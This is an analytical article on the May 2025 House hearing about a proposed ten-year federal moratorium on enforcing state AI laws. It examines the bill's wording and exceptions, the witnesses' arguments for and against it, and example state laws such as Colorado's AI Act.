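# The May 2025 House Hearing on a Federal Moratorium on State AI Laws

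## The hearing and what the moratorium would have blocked

On 21 May 2025 a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives held a hearing titled "AI Regulation and the Future of U.S. Leadership". Its chairman, the Florida Republican Gus Bilirakis, introduced it as a discussion of how Congress could help the AI industry grow without copying Europe's rules or falling behind China. But much of the argument was about a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state and local laws that regulate artificial intelligence. The subcommittee's parent, the House Energy and Commerce Committee, had approved the moratorium a week earlier. Members of both parties used the hearing to attack or defend it, and the Senate later dropped it.

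The moratorium was a form of preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. Republicans placed it in a bill moving through budget reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass budget-related measures by simple majority, without the 60 votes needed to end a filibuster. The committee approved its part of the bill at a markup, a session in which members amend a bill and vote on it.

### From the markup to the hearing

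Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the full committee, released the text on Sunday, 11 May, according to Tech Policy Press's *US House Committee Advances 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Regulation*. The markup began on 13 May and lasted more than 26 hours. Frank Pallone of New Jersey, the committee's senior Democrat, moved to strike the moratorium and lost by 29 votes to 24, according to *Almost Every House Republican Voted To Block State and Local Governments’ Ability*, a report by Center for American Progress Action, a liberal advocacy group that opposed the ban. The committee advanced the text on 14 May. On 16 May the House Budget Committee voted down the whole package, according to IAPP's *Proposed federal moratorium on US state-level AI regulation passes House committee*, and Republicans had to revive it.

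They had done so by the morning of the hearing. Guthrie and Pallone had spent the night at the Rules Committee, which sets the terms of floor debate, so colleagues read their opening statements. The subcommittee met at 10:20 a.m. and adjourned at 12:42 p.m., according to the printed record, the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *AI Regulation and the Future of U.S. Leadership* (2026).

Yvette Clarke, a New York Democrat, said she was "perplexed at the timing" because the subcommittee should have had this discussion before Republicans voted for the ban. Earlier in the session, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, had said that the hearing predated the markup, evidently meaning that it was planned before the markup. He found it "interesting" that the hearing had turned into a debate about the moratorium. The printed record gives no date for the committee's notice, so it cannot confirm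 his claim. Even if he was right, Clarke's objection stands, because the hearing still took place after the vote.

### The four witnesses

Two of the witnesses came with clear positions on the moratorium. Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at the free-market think tank R Street Institute, asked Congress to impose a moratorium and praised the one the committee had just passed. Amba Kak, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, a research centre critical of large technology companies, said the proposal "flies in the face of common sense" when there were so few federal protections.

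Sean Heather leads work on foreign regulation at the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's main business lobby. His opening statement was mostly about the EU AI Act, a 2024 law that regulates AI systems according to their risk. He warned that American states were starting to imitate the Act but took no position on the moratorium. Obernolte then asked him directly whether a moratorium was a good idea. Heather answered that "taking a timeout" to discuss the matter at the federal level was important, and that the Chamber would support a moratorium.

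Marc Bhargava's position on the moratorium is less clear. A managing director at General Catalyst, a venture capital firm that has invested in the AI developers Anthropic and Mistral, he wanted one federal framework in place of differing state rules. He also said that a complete absence of guardrails could cause real harm, and that Congress could require developers to publish basic documentation of their models. Obernolte described him as "supportive but with some caveats". Bhargava never mentioned the moratorium in his spoken testimony, and someone can prefer federal rules to state rules without wanting to suspend the state rules before federal ones exist.

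The printed record does not show who invited each witness. The questioning suggests that Democrats invited Kak, since seven of the eight Democrats who took a turn questioned only her. The eighth, Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, questioned Bhargava.

### The money and the ban

The moratorium was in section 43201 of the bill, in the version that reached the House from committee on 20 May, the day before the hearing (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025). The section first appropriated $500 million to the Department of Commerce, available until September 2035, to replace old business systems with commercial AI, adopt AI models and strengthen its cybersecurity. The ban was in subsection (c).

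Obernolte justified the ban by pointing to the $500 million Republicans had wanted to spend on bringing AI's productivity gains to the federal government. He said it would have been "nonsensical" to spend that money while a mass of state legislation interfered. Guthrie added in his statement that developers hampered by state rules might never build the tools the government needed, or might charge taxpayers more for them.

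This explains very little of the ban's breadth, because every authorised use of the money was within one department, while the ban covered hiring software, medical software and consumer chatbots that federal agencies might never buy. The appropriation did have a procedural use. Under the Senate's Byrd rule, senators can strike a provision from a reconciliation bill if it has no effect on the budget or only an incidental one. *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* (Frazier and Thierer, 2025), a guide by the R Street witness and the legal scholar Kevin Frazier, noted that supporters cited the $500 million to defend the moratorium's place in such a bill.

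### The ban, clause by clause

The moratorium's central sentence would have barred states and their political subdivisions from enforcing "any law or regulation" that regulated "artificial intelligence models, artificial intelligence systems, or automated decision systems" for ten years from enactment.

"Political subdivision" means cities, counties and other local governments. At the hearing, Marc Veasey, a Texas Democrat, cited a *Washington Post* investigation which found that New Orleans police had secretly used facial recognition in ways inconsistent with a 2022 city ordinance. Heather replied that this sounded like "an enforcement issue, not an AI issue", since the city already had a rule. But the ordinance restricts facial recognition, which is an AI system, so the moratorium would on its face have stopped the city from enforcing it. The moratorium would not have stopped federal agencies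 from applying federal law or Congress from passing new AI laws.

Under the moratorium, states could not "enforce" AI laws for ten years, but they could still pass new ones and keep existing ones on the books. It is less clear whether a private person could still sue under a state AI law, since the ban applied to governments. However, the drafters listed "civil liability" among the burdens that a surviving state law could not impose on AI, which suggests that they meant to block such suits too.

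No clause ended the ban early if Congress passed a federal AI law, and none obliged Congress to pass one.

The moratorium's definitions were broad. It defined an AI model as a software component that implements AI and uses computational, statistical or machine-learning techniques to turn inputs into outputs. An AI system was any data system, software, hardware, application, tool or utility that runs even partly on AI. An automated decision system was any computational process that issues a "simplified output", such as a score or a recommendation, "to materially influence or replace human decision making". The process could be derived from machine learning or AI, but also from "statistical modeling" or "data analytics". This definition covered ordinary credit scores and formulas that rank applicants for a public benefit, even where nobody would call the software AI.

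Opponents argued that the bill's definitions extended to data centres. The National Conference of State Legislatures warned the committee on 13 May that states would lose authority over their permitting and operation. Center for American Progress Action made the same argument in 2026, relying on the words "hardware" and "utility". The bill never mentions data centres, but its exceptions mention zoning and permitting, which fit construction better than software, so the opponents' reading is at least arguable.

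### The exceptions

Under a "rule of construction", the ban did not prohibit enforcement of a state law or regulation that:

- has the primary purpose and effect of removing legal obstacles to AI or easing its deployment;
- has the primary purpose and effect of streamlining licensing, permitting, routing, zoning, procurement or reporting in a way that eases the adoption of AI;
- places no substantive requirement on AI (as to design, performance, data handling, documentation, civil liability, tax, fees or anything else), unless federal law imposes the requirement, or a generally applicable law imposes it in the same manner on other systems with comparable functions;
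- charges no fee or bond, unless it is reasonable, reflects costs and treats AI like comparable systems.

A generally applicable law, which witnesses also called technology-neutral, covers conduct regardless of the technology a person uses. A ban on deceptive business practices is the usual example.

The drafters joined the four items with "and", which makes the exception unclear. If a state law had to meet all four, the moratorium would block even a ban on deceptive advertising, because the purpose of such a ban is not to ease the deployment of AI. Inside Global Tech, a legal blog, presented the items as alternatives, and so in effect did Frazier and Thierer. But if meeting any one item were enough, a state could regulate AI as heavily as it liked provided it charged no fee, and the moratorium would block almost nothing. Under the sensible interpretation, which falls between these two, a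 law survives if its purpose is to help AI along or if it satisfies the conditions on both requirements and fees. Courts could plausibly have adopted that interpretation, but only by departing from the literal wording.

Ordinary laws might also have survived because the ban covered only laws "regulating" AI. The bill did not define that word, and a statute that never mentions AI might not count as regulating it. Frazier and Thierer thought judges might read an ambiguity narrowly, because of a presumption that Congress does not displace states' traditional powers unless it clearly means to. They added that lawyers dispute whether the presumption applies when Congress has written preemption into the text.

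The wording changed before the floor vote. On the day of the hearing, the House Rules Committee voted 8 to 4 to send the bill to the floor with a substitute text, according to its *Providing for Consideration of the Bill (H.R.1) to Provide for Reconciliation* (2025). The version that the U.S. House of Representatives passed on 22 May barred laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI, but only AI "entered into interstate commerce". The second phrase probably did little to narrow the ban, since companies sell most commercial software across state lines, though it might have protected a state's rules for software that its own agencies built. The House version also dropped the words "software" and "application" from the definition of an AI system, but kept the awkward "and" in part of the list.

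The most important practical change was a new exception for any provision whose violation "carries a criminal penalty". Tech Policy Press credited the exception to members of the Rules Committee in *US House Passes 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Laws*.

### Four state laws under the text

Governor Jared Polis signed Colorado's AI Act in 2024, but by the time of the hearing he was backing a federal moratorium. The act was not yet in force. As signed, it covered "high-risk" systems, meaning AI that makes or substantially shapes a consequential decision about a person, such as one about a job, a loan, housing, insurance, schooling or health care. It required developers (the firms that build such systems) and deployers (those that use them on people) to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Developers had to document a system's data, limits and known risks for their customers.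 Deployers had to run a risk-management programme, carry out impact assessments and tell people when such a system was helping to decide about them. Anyone who received an adverse decision was to be given the reasons, a chance to correct wrong data and a way to appeal. Only the state's attorney general could enforce the act.

Nearly all of these duties are substantive requirements on AI systems that neither federal law nor a generally applicable law imposes. Under the moratorium, the attorney general could not have enforced the Act. Colorado's older ban on hiring discrimination would still have applied to an employer whose software discriminated, but the state could not have required the Act's assessments and notices, which are meant to catch discrimination before anyone sues.

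Suppose a state requires companies to tell customers when they are talking to an AI chatbot. The moratorium would have made this requirement unenforceable, however cheap it was to follow, because it applies to AI and not to comparable systems. A state could have tried to keep the rule enforceable by extending it to every automated agent, including scripted ones that use no AI. Whether a scripted menu and a modern chatbot perform "comparable functions" is the sort of question that Frazier and Thierer expected to end in litigation.

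**An election deepfake law.** Suppose a state requires campaigns to label AI-generated video of a candidate. The law firm Jones Walker listed rules on political deepfakes among those the moratorium would block, and a statute written specifically for AI probably would have been blocked. The state could have argued that the duty falls on whoever publishes the video, so the law regulates campaigning rather than AI. A law against deceptively altered video, whether or not AI was used, would have been more likely to survive. Under the bill's text as of 21 May, a criminal penalty would have made no difference. The version the House passed the next day would have spared provisions that carried a criminal penalty, but not any purely civil remedy beside them.

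An ordinary consumer protection statute against deceptive business practices applies to a firm that lies about its product, whether the product is a chatbot or a used car. Such a statute probably does not count as "regulating" AI. If it did, the exception for generally applicable laws was meant for this kind of case, and the statute would have survived on any reading except the strict reading of "and". But if a state used the statute to issue special rules for AI, those rules could have been blocked even if the statute survived. Frazier and Thierer gave a similar example from privacy law, in which a state might lose an amendment to its general statute that required impact assessments only from companies using AI models.

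### Who had read the bill correctly

Obernolte told critics at the hearing to "read the freaking bill". He said states could still enforce any law that did not specifically target AI, including laws on fraud and deception. The fourth example supports this, allowing for how the exceptions were drafted. Pallone's statement, which Kim Schrier of Washington read out, described a ban covering "any artificial intelligence or automated decision-making system". That was also accurate, based on the definitions, because Pallone was describing which technologies the ban covered, while Obernolte was describing which laws it left in force.

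Pallone had the stronger argument about the laws that divided the parties. He named state rules on disclosing the use of AI, on election deepfakes and on automated denials of health care, housing and jobs. Most such laws single out AI or automated decisions, so they would be blocked under Obernolte's own test, which was whether a law specifically targets AI. Bloomberg Law's *State Policymakers On Guard Against Future Federal AI Preemption* (2025) reported that Public Citizen, a consumer group opposed to the ban, counted at least 200 state laws that the proposal would have blocked. The report concerned a later, five-year version, so the number is only a rough guide to the House text.

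Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican who had voted against his state's AI Act as a legislator, said he had found about three pages of exceptions, so the measure was "not a complete moratorium". The exceptions appear on three printed pages and take up about forty short lines of large type. Two of them protect laws that make AI easier to deploy, and the others protect laws that treat AI like everything else. None would have saved a civil rule that gave people extra protection against AI specifically.

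When Evans asked whether states could still keep children safe, Thierer said yes, through technology-neutral laws. He also told Evans that under the rule of construction the primary purpose was to remove legal impediments to AI. That misdescribes the clause, where the phrase describes the state laws that would survive, not the aim of the moratorium itself. Schrier exaggerated the moratorium's reach when she said that no state would be able to regulate anything. Her specific worry, about AI-generated sexual images of children, was better founded that morning than a day later, when the House adopted an exception for criminal penalties. Until then, the moratorium had no separate exception for a state criminal law written specifically against such images.

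Even supporters of the moratorium suggested a state law that it would have blocked. Frazier and Thierer wrote that a state worried about AI-driven discrimination in lending could instead strengthen its anti-discrimination law "for all automated decision-making systems used in lending". But automated decision systems were one of the three things the moratorium barred states from regulating. To be reasonably safe, the state would have had to write a rule that covered all lending decisions, whether or not the lender used an automated system.

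## The case for stopping state AI laws

Supporters wanted a broad ban because they thought states were writing AI rules faster than companies could follow them. Legislators had introduced more than 1,000 AI bills in the first five months of 2025, and the bills differed even in how they defined "artificial intelligence". A company that sold software nationwide might have to satisfy 50 sets of rules. Supporters argued that large companies could hire lawyers to deal with this but small start-ups could not, and that with fewer start-ups, American AI would advance more slowly and China would catch up.

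Supporters called these differing rules a "patchwork". Some opponents of the moratorium disliked the patchwork too. Trahan said it was "not good for innovation, for business, or consumers", but she thought the moratorium would give Congress another reason to put off acting.

### Counting the bills

Obernolte told the hearing that the thousand bills made the issue urgent. Frazier and Thierer (2025) had already used the number on 9 May in *1,000 AI Bills*, which urged Congress to override state AI rules. They wrote that most of the bills came from the states. They also approved of some, including bills to study how government uses AI and a Montana law protecting the public's right to use computing power.

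Totals this large depend on a broad definition of an AI bill. MultiState, a firm that tracks legislation for clients, counted 1,136 bills by late November in *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025), including those that set up study committees, funded AI education or dealt with self-driving cars. Its *How Deepfake Regulation Dominated State AI Policy in 2025* gave final figures for the year of 1,208 bills introduced and 144 enacted. Only 28 of the new laws placed mandates on private companies, and most of those covered a single industry or use.

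Narrower counts are much smaller. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025) found 210 bills that could affect private companies' development or use of AI, of which 20 had passed. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, reviewed the bills in *Mythbusting the supposed "1,000+ AI state bills that would hobble innovation"* and concluded that roughly 40% were not really about AI, and that perhaps 40 bills a year mattered to companies building the most advanced models.

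So the headline number greatly overstated how many rules companies would have to follow. But state AI legislation was still growing. Free State Foundation's *State Lawmakers Are Not Waiting for Washington to Regulate AI* (2026) reports that states enacted 99 AI laws in 2024 and that legislators had introduced over 800 more bills by 20 March 2026.

Conflicts between state laws matter more to a company than the number of laws. In *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*, a Carnegie Endowment study, Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025) found that state laws had not caused the feared chaos by September 2025. Most dealt with particular uses of AI, and only Colorado had put extensive duties on developers. But Fu and Phillips-Robins thought conflict was still possible, especially over how companies build large models, which are much the same product in every state.

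Supporters worried mostly about future state laws. Frazier and Thierer cited New York's RAISE Act, then a bill, which would have required yearly outside audits of large AI developers. If several states copied it with different standards, a developer might need a different auditor for each. Obernolte added that states become attached to their own laws. He blamed states for blocking a national privacy standard and wanted Congress to act on AI before the same thing happened. The Carnegie study partly supports him. It found that preemption has worked best after conflicting state laws have started to multiply but before they become entrenched.

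### Small firms and China

Bhargava gave the only first-hand account of working under differing state rules. Before joining General Catalyst, he founded a digital-asset company, which the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase later bought. He said the company struggled against a larger competitor because it lacked the lawyers and compliance staff to check the rules state by state. His account makes it plausible that differing state AI laws would put small firms at a disadvantage, although his experience was in finance, not AI.

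Differing definitions add to the cost. Thierer told Evans that Colorado had struggled to define "developer", "deployer" and "consequential decision", and that state bills defined "artificial intelligence" differently. A start-up might then be covered in one state and exempt in another, and would have to pay for legal advice to find out.

Ben Rossen, a lawyer at OpenAI, doubted that state AI laws would fit together as well as state privacy laws do, according to IAPP's *How proposed AI enforcement moratorium cuts into US state-level powers* (2025). He described the patchwork of privacy laws as "manageable" because the laws share concepts.

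States can also exempt small firms. California's SB 53, enacted later in 2025, requires only large developers of the most advanced models to publish safety frameworks, so a two-person startup would not have to write one. The argument that state laws burden small firms is stronger against laws like Colorado's, which put duties on ordinary companies that build or use software for hiring or lending.

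Nobody at the hearing could say what state AI laws would cost. Evans asked Heather for data on the financial effects of a patchwork of state laws, and Heather gave a European estimate instead. He knew of no good data on the cost of complying with Colorado's law, because states were not yet enforcing such laws.

The China argument had the same gap, because no witness estimated how much state laws would slow American companies. Bhargava said Chinese models were 85 to 90% of the way to the best American ones. He argued that because models changed every three to six months, even a short delay could leave a company well behind. Guthrie feared a system in which companies sent algorithms for approval to a body like the Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines, while China was "just turning them out". But when Russell Fry, a South Carolina Republican, asked whether America risked creating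 a culture of prior permission, Heather said he did not know that it was at risk "yet", though he thought states were heading that way.

### Europe as the warning

Heather first objected that the EU had written its AI Act without checking which AI harms its existing laws on products and services already covered, and that it had classed too many uses of AI as high-risk. He also objected to the Act's voluntary code of practice, which he expected regulators to treat as the standard for compliance. He thought the code would force companies to reveal valuable technical knowledge to regulators and potentially to competitors, including Chinese ones. He argued that these disclosures could help people misuse powerful systems and weaken the incentive to invest.

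Fines under the EU's AI Act can reach 7% of a company's worldwide annual sales. Bilirakis said American companies had paid 83% of all fines under the GDPR, the EU's general data protection law, and Heather expected the AI Act to follow the same pattern. Many of the largest companies handling Europeans' data are American, so that share does not prove bias.

Heather named Colorado, California, Texas and Virginia as states whose proposals echoed Europe's approach. Kak denied that Colorado's law followed the EU model, saying it required only basic disclosures and impact assessments. But Colorado's law and the EU's share the idea of "high-risk" systems, so Heather's comparison was reasonable. His fear that the approach would spread has less support, because Virginia's governor vetoed a similar bill and Texas heavily narrowed its own before passing it.

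Heather also used Europe to argue for federal control, saying that the EU would never let its member states regulate AI by themselves. That is a good argument for a single set of rules but a weaker one for the moratorium, because the EU overrode national rules by passing a common law, and the moratorium contained no such law.

Two supporters, Guthrie and Heather, said that complying with one part of the EU's AI Act would cost 330,000 euros. Neither named the study behind the figure, but it matches the top of a range in a 2021 study that the Brussels think tank CEPS helped carry out for the European Commission. That study put the cost of setting up a quality management system (documented procedures for building and checking a product) at 193,000 to 330,000 euros. If this was their source, the figure is a one-off cost for a company that makes high-risk AI and doesn't already have such a system,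 and it was estimated before the EU had settled the Act's text.

The other figure came from Thierer and Fry, who quoted a *Wall Street Journal* article saying that European businesses spend 40% of their IT budgets on complying with regulations. The number comes from a survey that Amazon's cloud business, AWS, commissioned from the research firm Strand Partners. According to AWS's *Building trust in AI* (2025), the businesses estimated that 40% of their IT spending went on "compliance-related costs", which covers compliance of every kind. Little of this spending can reflect the AI Act, since most of the Act's duties did not yet apply. The survey also found that 68% of businesses struggled to understand their responsibilities under the Act, which is better evidence for Thierer's complaint about complexity.

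Trahan argued that regulation was a poor explanation for Europe's shortage of large technology companies. She pointed to America's research funding, openness to skilled immigrants and lenient bankruptcy laws. Bhargava largely agreed, adding that Europe's many languages split its market, but he still thought overregulation was one cause. He said European companies backed by his firm had sent auditors material on their models and waited over a year for an answer.

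### Thierer's learning period

In his written testimony, *AI Regulation and the Future of US Leadership*, Thierer (2025) combined the complaints about Europe and the states, warning of a squeeze between the "Brussels Effect" of European regulation and the "Sacramento Effect" of state and local mandates. Many leading AI developers are based in California, so a law passed in Sacramento, the state capital, could shape products sold everywhere.

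He wanted Congress to treat AI as it had treated the internet in the 1990s. He said the internet was "born free" because Congress let companies build first and relied on existing law to deal with harm. By 2022 the American digital economy produced over $4 trillion in output and supported 8.9 million jobs. The industry did very well under light regulation, but these figures don't measure how much of its success came from that approach.

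The moratorium would serve as a "learning period", a limited time in which governments would rely on generally applicable laws while policymakers studied which problems needed new rules. Thierer had proposed the idea in 2024. *House Moratorium on State AI Laws is Over-Broad, Unproductive, and Likely Unconstitutional* (Goodman, 2025) describes Thierer's original version as more modest than the House text. Thierer's version would have blocked new general-purpose AI regulators but let states require transparency, whereas the House text listed documentation among the requirements that states could not impose on AI.

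Thierer's main precedent was the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, which stopped states and localities from taxing internet access or placing multiple or discriminatory taxes on online commerce. The trade association CCIA tried to measure the act's benefit in *Learning from Internet Tax Freedom* (2025). It started from a study estimating that taxes that raised broadband prices by 2.5% would have led to about five million fewer connections. From this it calculated that the act had added about $48 billion to the economy in 2014.

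The tax act, like the proposed moratorium, let states apply general rules to a new technology as long as they did not single it out. But Goodman, a law professor at Rutgers, noted that the act covered one well-defined subject and at first lasted three years. The moratorium would have lasted ten years and covered almost every kind of AI rule, even rules for a product that a Tennessee company made for Tennessee schools.

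Another difference is that the state loses revenue when Congress bans a tax, whereas patients may be harmed when it suspends a rule on automated denials of health care. CCIA's estimate cannot show whether suspending such a rule is worthwhile, because it measures how higher prices reduce internet use but does not measure the harm that the rule prevents.

The other precedent in Thierer's written testimony was the Commercial Space Launch Amendments Act of 2004, which limited regulation of private human spaceflight. The act did create a learning period, but it held back federal regulations, so it offers little guidance on overriding the states. Both precedents also suggest that such pauses tend to last. Congress made the tax ban permanent in 2016, and in 2025 the spaceflight moratorium was due to run until 2028.

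Supporters disagreed about what the Telecommunications Act of 1996 had shown. Frazier and Thierer cited it as a case in which Congress overrode state rules without substituting a new regulatory regime, while Bhargava praised it for creating the national framework that the internet needed. Fu and Phillips-Robins found that when Congress overrides state laws, it has typically replaced them with a federal rule. Airline deregulation in 1978 is a partial exception. Congress cut back federal economic regulation and barred states from setting rates or routes, but a federal agency still regulated safety.

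Bhargava also wanted more from Congress than Thierer did. Laurel Lee, a Florida Republican, asked him about model cards, short documents that describe an AI model's purpose, limits and training data. He said Congress should make such disclosures mandatory if it kept them minimal. When asked about federal standards, Thierer supported voluntary ones. He and Frazier had written that Congress might eventually require some transparency from the most advanced systems, but they considered those details less important than first removing the states' powers.

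### The governors and the TAKE IT DOWN Act

Supporters quoted Democratic governors to show that the worry was bipartisan. Jared Polis was the most useful to them because he had signed the Colorado act. Evans read several criticisms of the law before revealing that they were Polis's. When Polis signed it, he had warned of "a complex compliance regime" and asked Congress for a "cohesive federal approach" that would override differing state rules. In August 2025 he called a special session to amend the act, but legislators could not agree on changes and postponed the act to June 2026.

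His change of position is good evidence that Colorado's law was hard to put into practice. It is less clear evidence for the moratorium, even though he endorsed it, because in 2024 he had already asked for a federal approach to replace the state rules.

Thierer also cited Ned Lamont of Connecticut, who worried about "a patchwork quilt of regulations", and Gavin Newsom of California, who had vetoed SB 1047, a bill to regulate developers of the most advanced models. But Thierer credited only Polis with endorsing the moratorium, and Newsom later signed SB 53. The vetoes in California and Virginia show that governors took overregulation seriously and that states could stop it without help from Congress.

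Republicans cited the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump had signed two days before the hearing, as an example of the kind of AI law they wanted. It requires online platforms to remove sexual images published without the subject's consent, whether real or AI-generated, within two days of a victim's request. The House had passed it 409 to 2. In his statement, Guthrie called it a "prime example" of a narrow law that fills a specific gap.

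Kak replied that states had acted on deepfakes well before Congress did. She was right. According to Fu and Phillips-Robins, 22 states passed laws in 2024 against AI-generated child sexual abuse material or other nonconsensual sexual images. But she overstated the share of all proposed state legislation that concerned deepfakes when she said it was about half. MultiState's *Deepfake Legislation in 2025 Dominates State AI Bills Signed into Law* (2025) put the share at 28%, or 301 of 1,080 bills, though it was close to half among the AI laws that states enacted that year.

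Schrier welcomed the act but objected that it helps victims only after someone has published the image. She wanted states to be free to prevent the harm. She said the first recommendation of an AI task force in her state, Washington, was to strengthen protections against AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

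## The case against the moratorium

Schrier complained that the TAKE IT DOWN Act helps victims only after the fact, and Kak made a similar point a main part of her testimony. She said that "prevention is the cure" for a range of AI harms because some cannot be put right later. Her main example was Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida who killed himself after becoming attached to a chatbot. Without state rules, she said, people would have to rely on slow and costly lawsuits.

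The argument works better for some harms than for others. Kak also described a grandmother in Texas who got a call from what sounded like her grandson, asking for bail money. A suspicious bank teller stepped in. Swindlers who ignore the laws against fraud would probably ignore a law on voice cloning too, although a state could put duties on the companies that sell the software. A companion chatbot is easier to regulate because a known company designs it. Before anyone is hurt, a state can require that company to remind users that they are talking to a machine, as Kak proposed.

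Kak also warned against delay. In the AI Now Institute interview *The GOP Bill That Would Unleash AI Is Getting Closer to Passing*, she said experience with social media had shown that it is "close to impossible to play catch up" once harmful business models have taken hold. Obernolte had the same worry about state laws becoming entrenched. Both sides also cited the speed of AI. Bhargava took it as a reason not to slow companies down, while Schrier said that three months was a long time in AI and ten years "an infinity".

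### How narrow the state laws were

Kak called the state measures nimble and targeted, and said they had "weeded out the bad apples". She considered it the bare minimum to tell people when AI affects decisions about their health care, schooling or jobs. In the AI Now Institute's *Trump's Big Beautiful Handout to the AI Industry*, she argued that the broadest laws, in California and Colorado, mostly concerned openness about when companies use AI, while other states had acted against political deepfakes, AI "revenge porn" and health insurers' use of AI.

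The counts of enacted laws mostly support her. The Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, pointed to an IAPP tracker that lists only bills applying generally to private organisations. As of July 2025, it listed 56 bills, six of which had passed. Some of the narrow laws came from Republican states. *Matsui Letter Opposing AI Moratorium and Proposed AI Preemption Executive Order* (Matsui, 2025), written that November, cites Utah, which requires certain disclosures from companies that use generative AI and later added provisions on mental health chatbots.

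State laws against deepfakes were common, although Kak overstated the share of state bills that concerned them. Public Citizen told senators that two-thirds of states had banned deepfake pornography and that half had laws on election deepfakes. It added that the pornography bans let victims sue, which the new federal TAKE IT DOWN Act does not. The moratorium could therefore have taken away that remedy.

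Colorado's law fits her argument less well. She told Kevin Mullin, a California Democrat, that its disclosures and impact assessments were "the stuff of common sense". She did not mention its duty of reasonable care or its right of appeal, which may be sensible but go well beyond transparency.

Late in the hearing, Kak objected to how much time the subcommittee had spent on European law, which she said had "nothing in common" with state laws. Thierer had told members that many of the thousand state bills copied Europe's "heavyhanded approach", and Heather had also warned of European influence. But Thierer was describing bills, most of which would never become law, while Kak was mainly defending laws that states had passed. A ban on deepfake pornography, for example, owes little to European law. Kak was right about most of the laws passed, though "nothing in common" is too strong for Colorado's.

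### Arkansas and Michigan

Kak reminded members that governments and companies had been using automated systems on people for a decade before chatbots. She cited one that cut the home care of 4,000 disabled people in Arkansas and another that falsely accused 40,000 people in Michigan of unemployment insurance fraud.

The Arkansas Department of Human Services ran the first system. In 2016 it began using an algorithm instead of nurses' judgement to set how many hours of home care each person received through Medicaid, the public health programme for people on low incomes. Some people lost hours although their health had not improved. Legal Aid of Arkansas sued on behalf of patients, and in 2017 the state's Supreme Court upheld a temporary order against the algorithm. The department had adopted the algorithm without the public notice that Arkansas's Administrative Procedure Act requires. In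 2018 a trial judge struck down the rule that introduced it.

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used a system called MiDAS from 2013 to 2015. It treated discrepancies in claimants' records as signs of fraud, often with no human check, and the agency demanded repayment plus penalties of up to four times the sum. The state later reviewed about 22,000 fraud findings that MiDAS had made without human review and found 93% of them wrong. The agency refunded millions of dollars. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that victims could seek damages under the state constitution's due process guarantee, and the state agreed to a $20 million settlement.

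The moratorium's definition of an automated decision system was broad enough to cover both systems, even though they applied fixed rules and had little in common with a modern chatbot.

These cases support Thierer's argument more than Kak acknowledged. The victims won under an administrative procedure act and a constitution, which apply whatever technology an agency uses and which the moratorium would probably have left in force. The offenders were also state governments, so the cases are odd evidence for trusting states to protect people from AI.

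But the victims won late. Michigan's settlement came seven years after the agency stopped using the system in this way. The Arkansas ruling was also narrow, because the court objected to how the department had adopted the algorithm, not to how the algorithm treated patients. Neither body of law made the agency test its system before using it on people. After the scandal, Michigan changed its unemployment law so that an employee must examine the facts before the agency finds fraud. The moratorium could have cast doubt on whether anyone could enforce this specific rule for automated decisions. So the two cases support Kak's argument for prevention, although they also show that people had some protection without AI-specific laws.

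Kak had earlier expressed more confidence in existing law. At a previous House hearing, she told The Hill that "we already have many of the regulatory tools that we need". She was arguing that Congress should not discard years of regulation and start again. That argument is consistent with opposing the moratorium, but it is harder to reconcile with her 2025 claim that companies would not be selling products that exploit children if general rules were enough.

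### A gift to Big Tech?

Schakowsky (2025), the subcommittee's senior Democrat, called the ban a "big handout to Big Tech" in *Statement of Subcommittee Ranking Member Jan Schakowsky*. In *Statement of Subcommittee Member Lori Trahan*, Trahan (2025) said the winners would be the chief executives who had sat behind President Trump at his inauguration. The House Energy and Commerce Committee also printed *Critical Questions for the House Hearing Examining a Federal Restriction on State*, in which Keesing and Sunderland (2025) wrote that Big Tech had "quietly executed a legislative coup".

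Leading technology companies supported the pause, according to the law firm Kelley Drye's *Bipartisan Coalition of State AGs Oppose Federal Effort to Block State*, but nobody at the hearing produced evidence that the companies had written the provision.

Kak argued that the largest companies control the market because they own the enormous resources needed to build ever larger models. Smaller firms depend on those companies for the inputs to build a product and the channels to reach customers, which she said lets Big Tech "play kingmaker". She said the market now consisted of Big Tech and a few other firms that depended on it for survival. OpenAI, for example, had relied on Microsoft for money and computing power, and Anthropic on Amazon and Google.

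Bhargava credited start-ups with America's lead. He pointed out that very few people had heard of OpenAI before it launched ChatGPT in November 2022. His account is compatible with Kak's, because a new company can overtake Google's products while renting its computers from Microsoft. But it counts against her suggestion that the AI boom had brought only "more of the same".

Obernolte rejected the charge that the moratorium was a giveaway to Big Tech. He said Big Tech had the "regulatory sophistication" to deal with a thousand different state laws, but "two innovators in a garage" trying to start the next OpenAI or Google could not deal with them. Heather added that many of the businesses using AI in nursing, accounting and call centres would be small or medium-sized.

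Obernolte was right that small firms find it harder than large ones to track many laws. But large firms can also gain from not having to comply, even if they are good at it. The moratorium had no size limit, so it would also have blocked bills written only for large developers, such as New York's RAISE Act. Blocking those bills would not have directly helped a two-person startup. If small firms were the only concern, Congress could have exempted them from state AI laws and left the laws in force for everyone else.

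Kak also pointed out that many small businesses buy AI rather than build it. She said some sellers make claims they cannot back up, and that lobbyists for the largest developers blame the smaller firms using their systems when something goes wrong. Those firms often lack the information to find out why. A rule requiring developers to document their systems, like the one in Colorado's act, would help them. But the act also gives these firms duties of their own, so a small firm could benefit from one part of the law and struggle with another.

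### Protections first, preemption afterwards

Kathy Castor, a Florida Democrat, said Republicans had put "the cart before the horse" by approving the moratorium before they had a federal framework. Schrier wanted Congress to pass essential national protections first and "then deal with preemption". Since Trahan had agreed that a patchwork of state laws was bad for business and consumers, and Pallone wanted strong federal legislation, much of the dispute was over what should happen until Congress passed such legislation, and how far preemption should reach. Mullin wanted Congress to legislate where federal action made sense, but without "blanket" preemption.

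Obernolte defended the Republicans' order of steps as a way to get everyone to negotiate. "No one wants this to be 10 years," he said, and he hoped the moratorium would last only months. Trahan thought the Republicans' approach would discourage negotiation.

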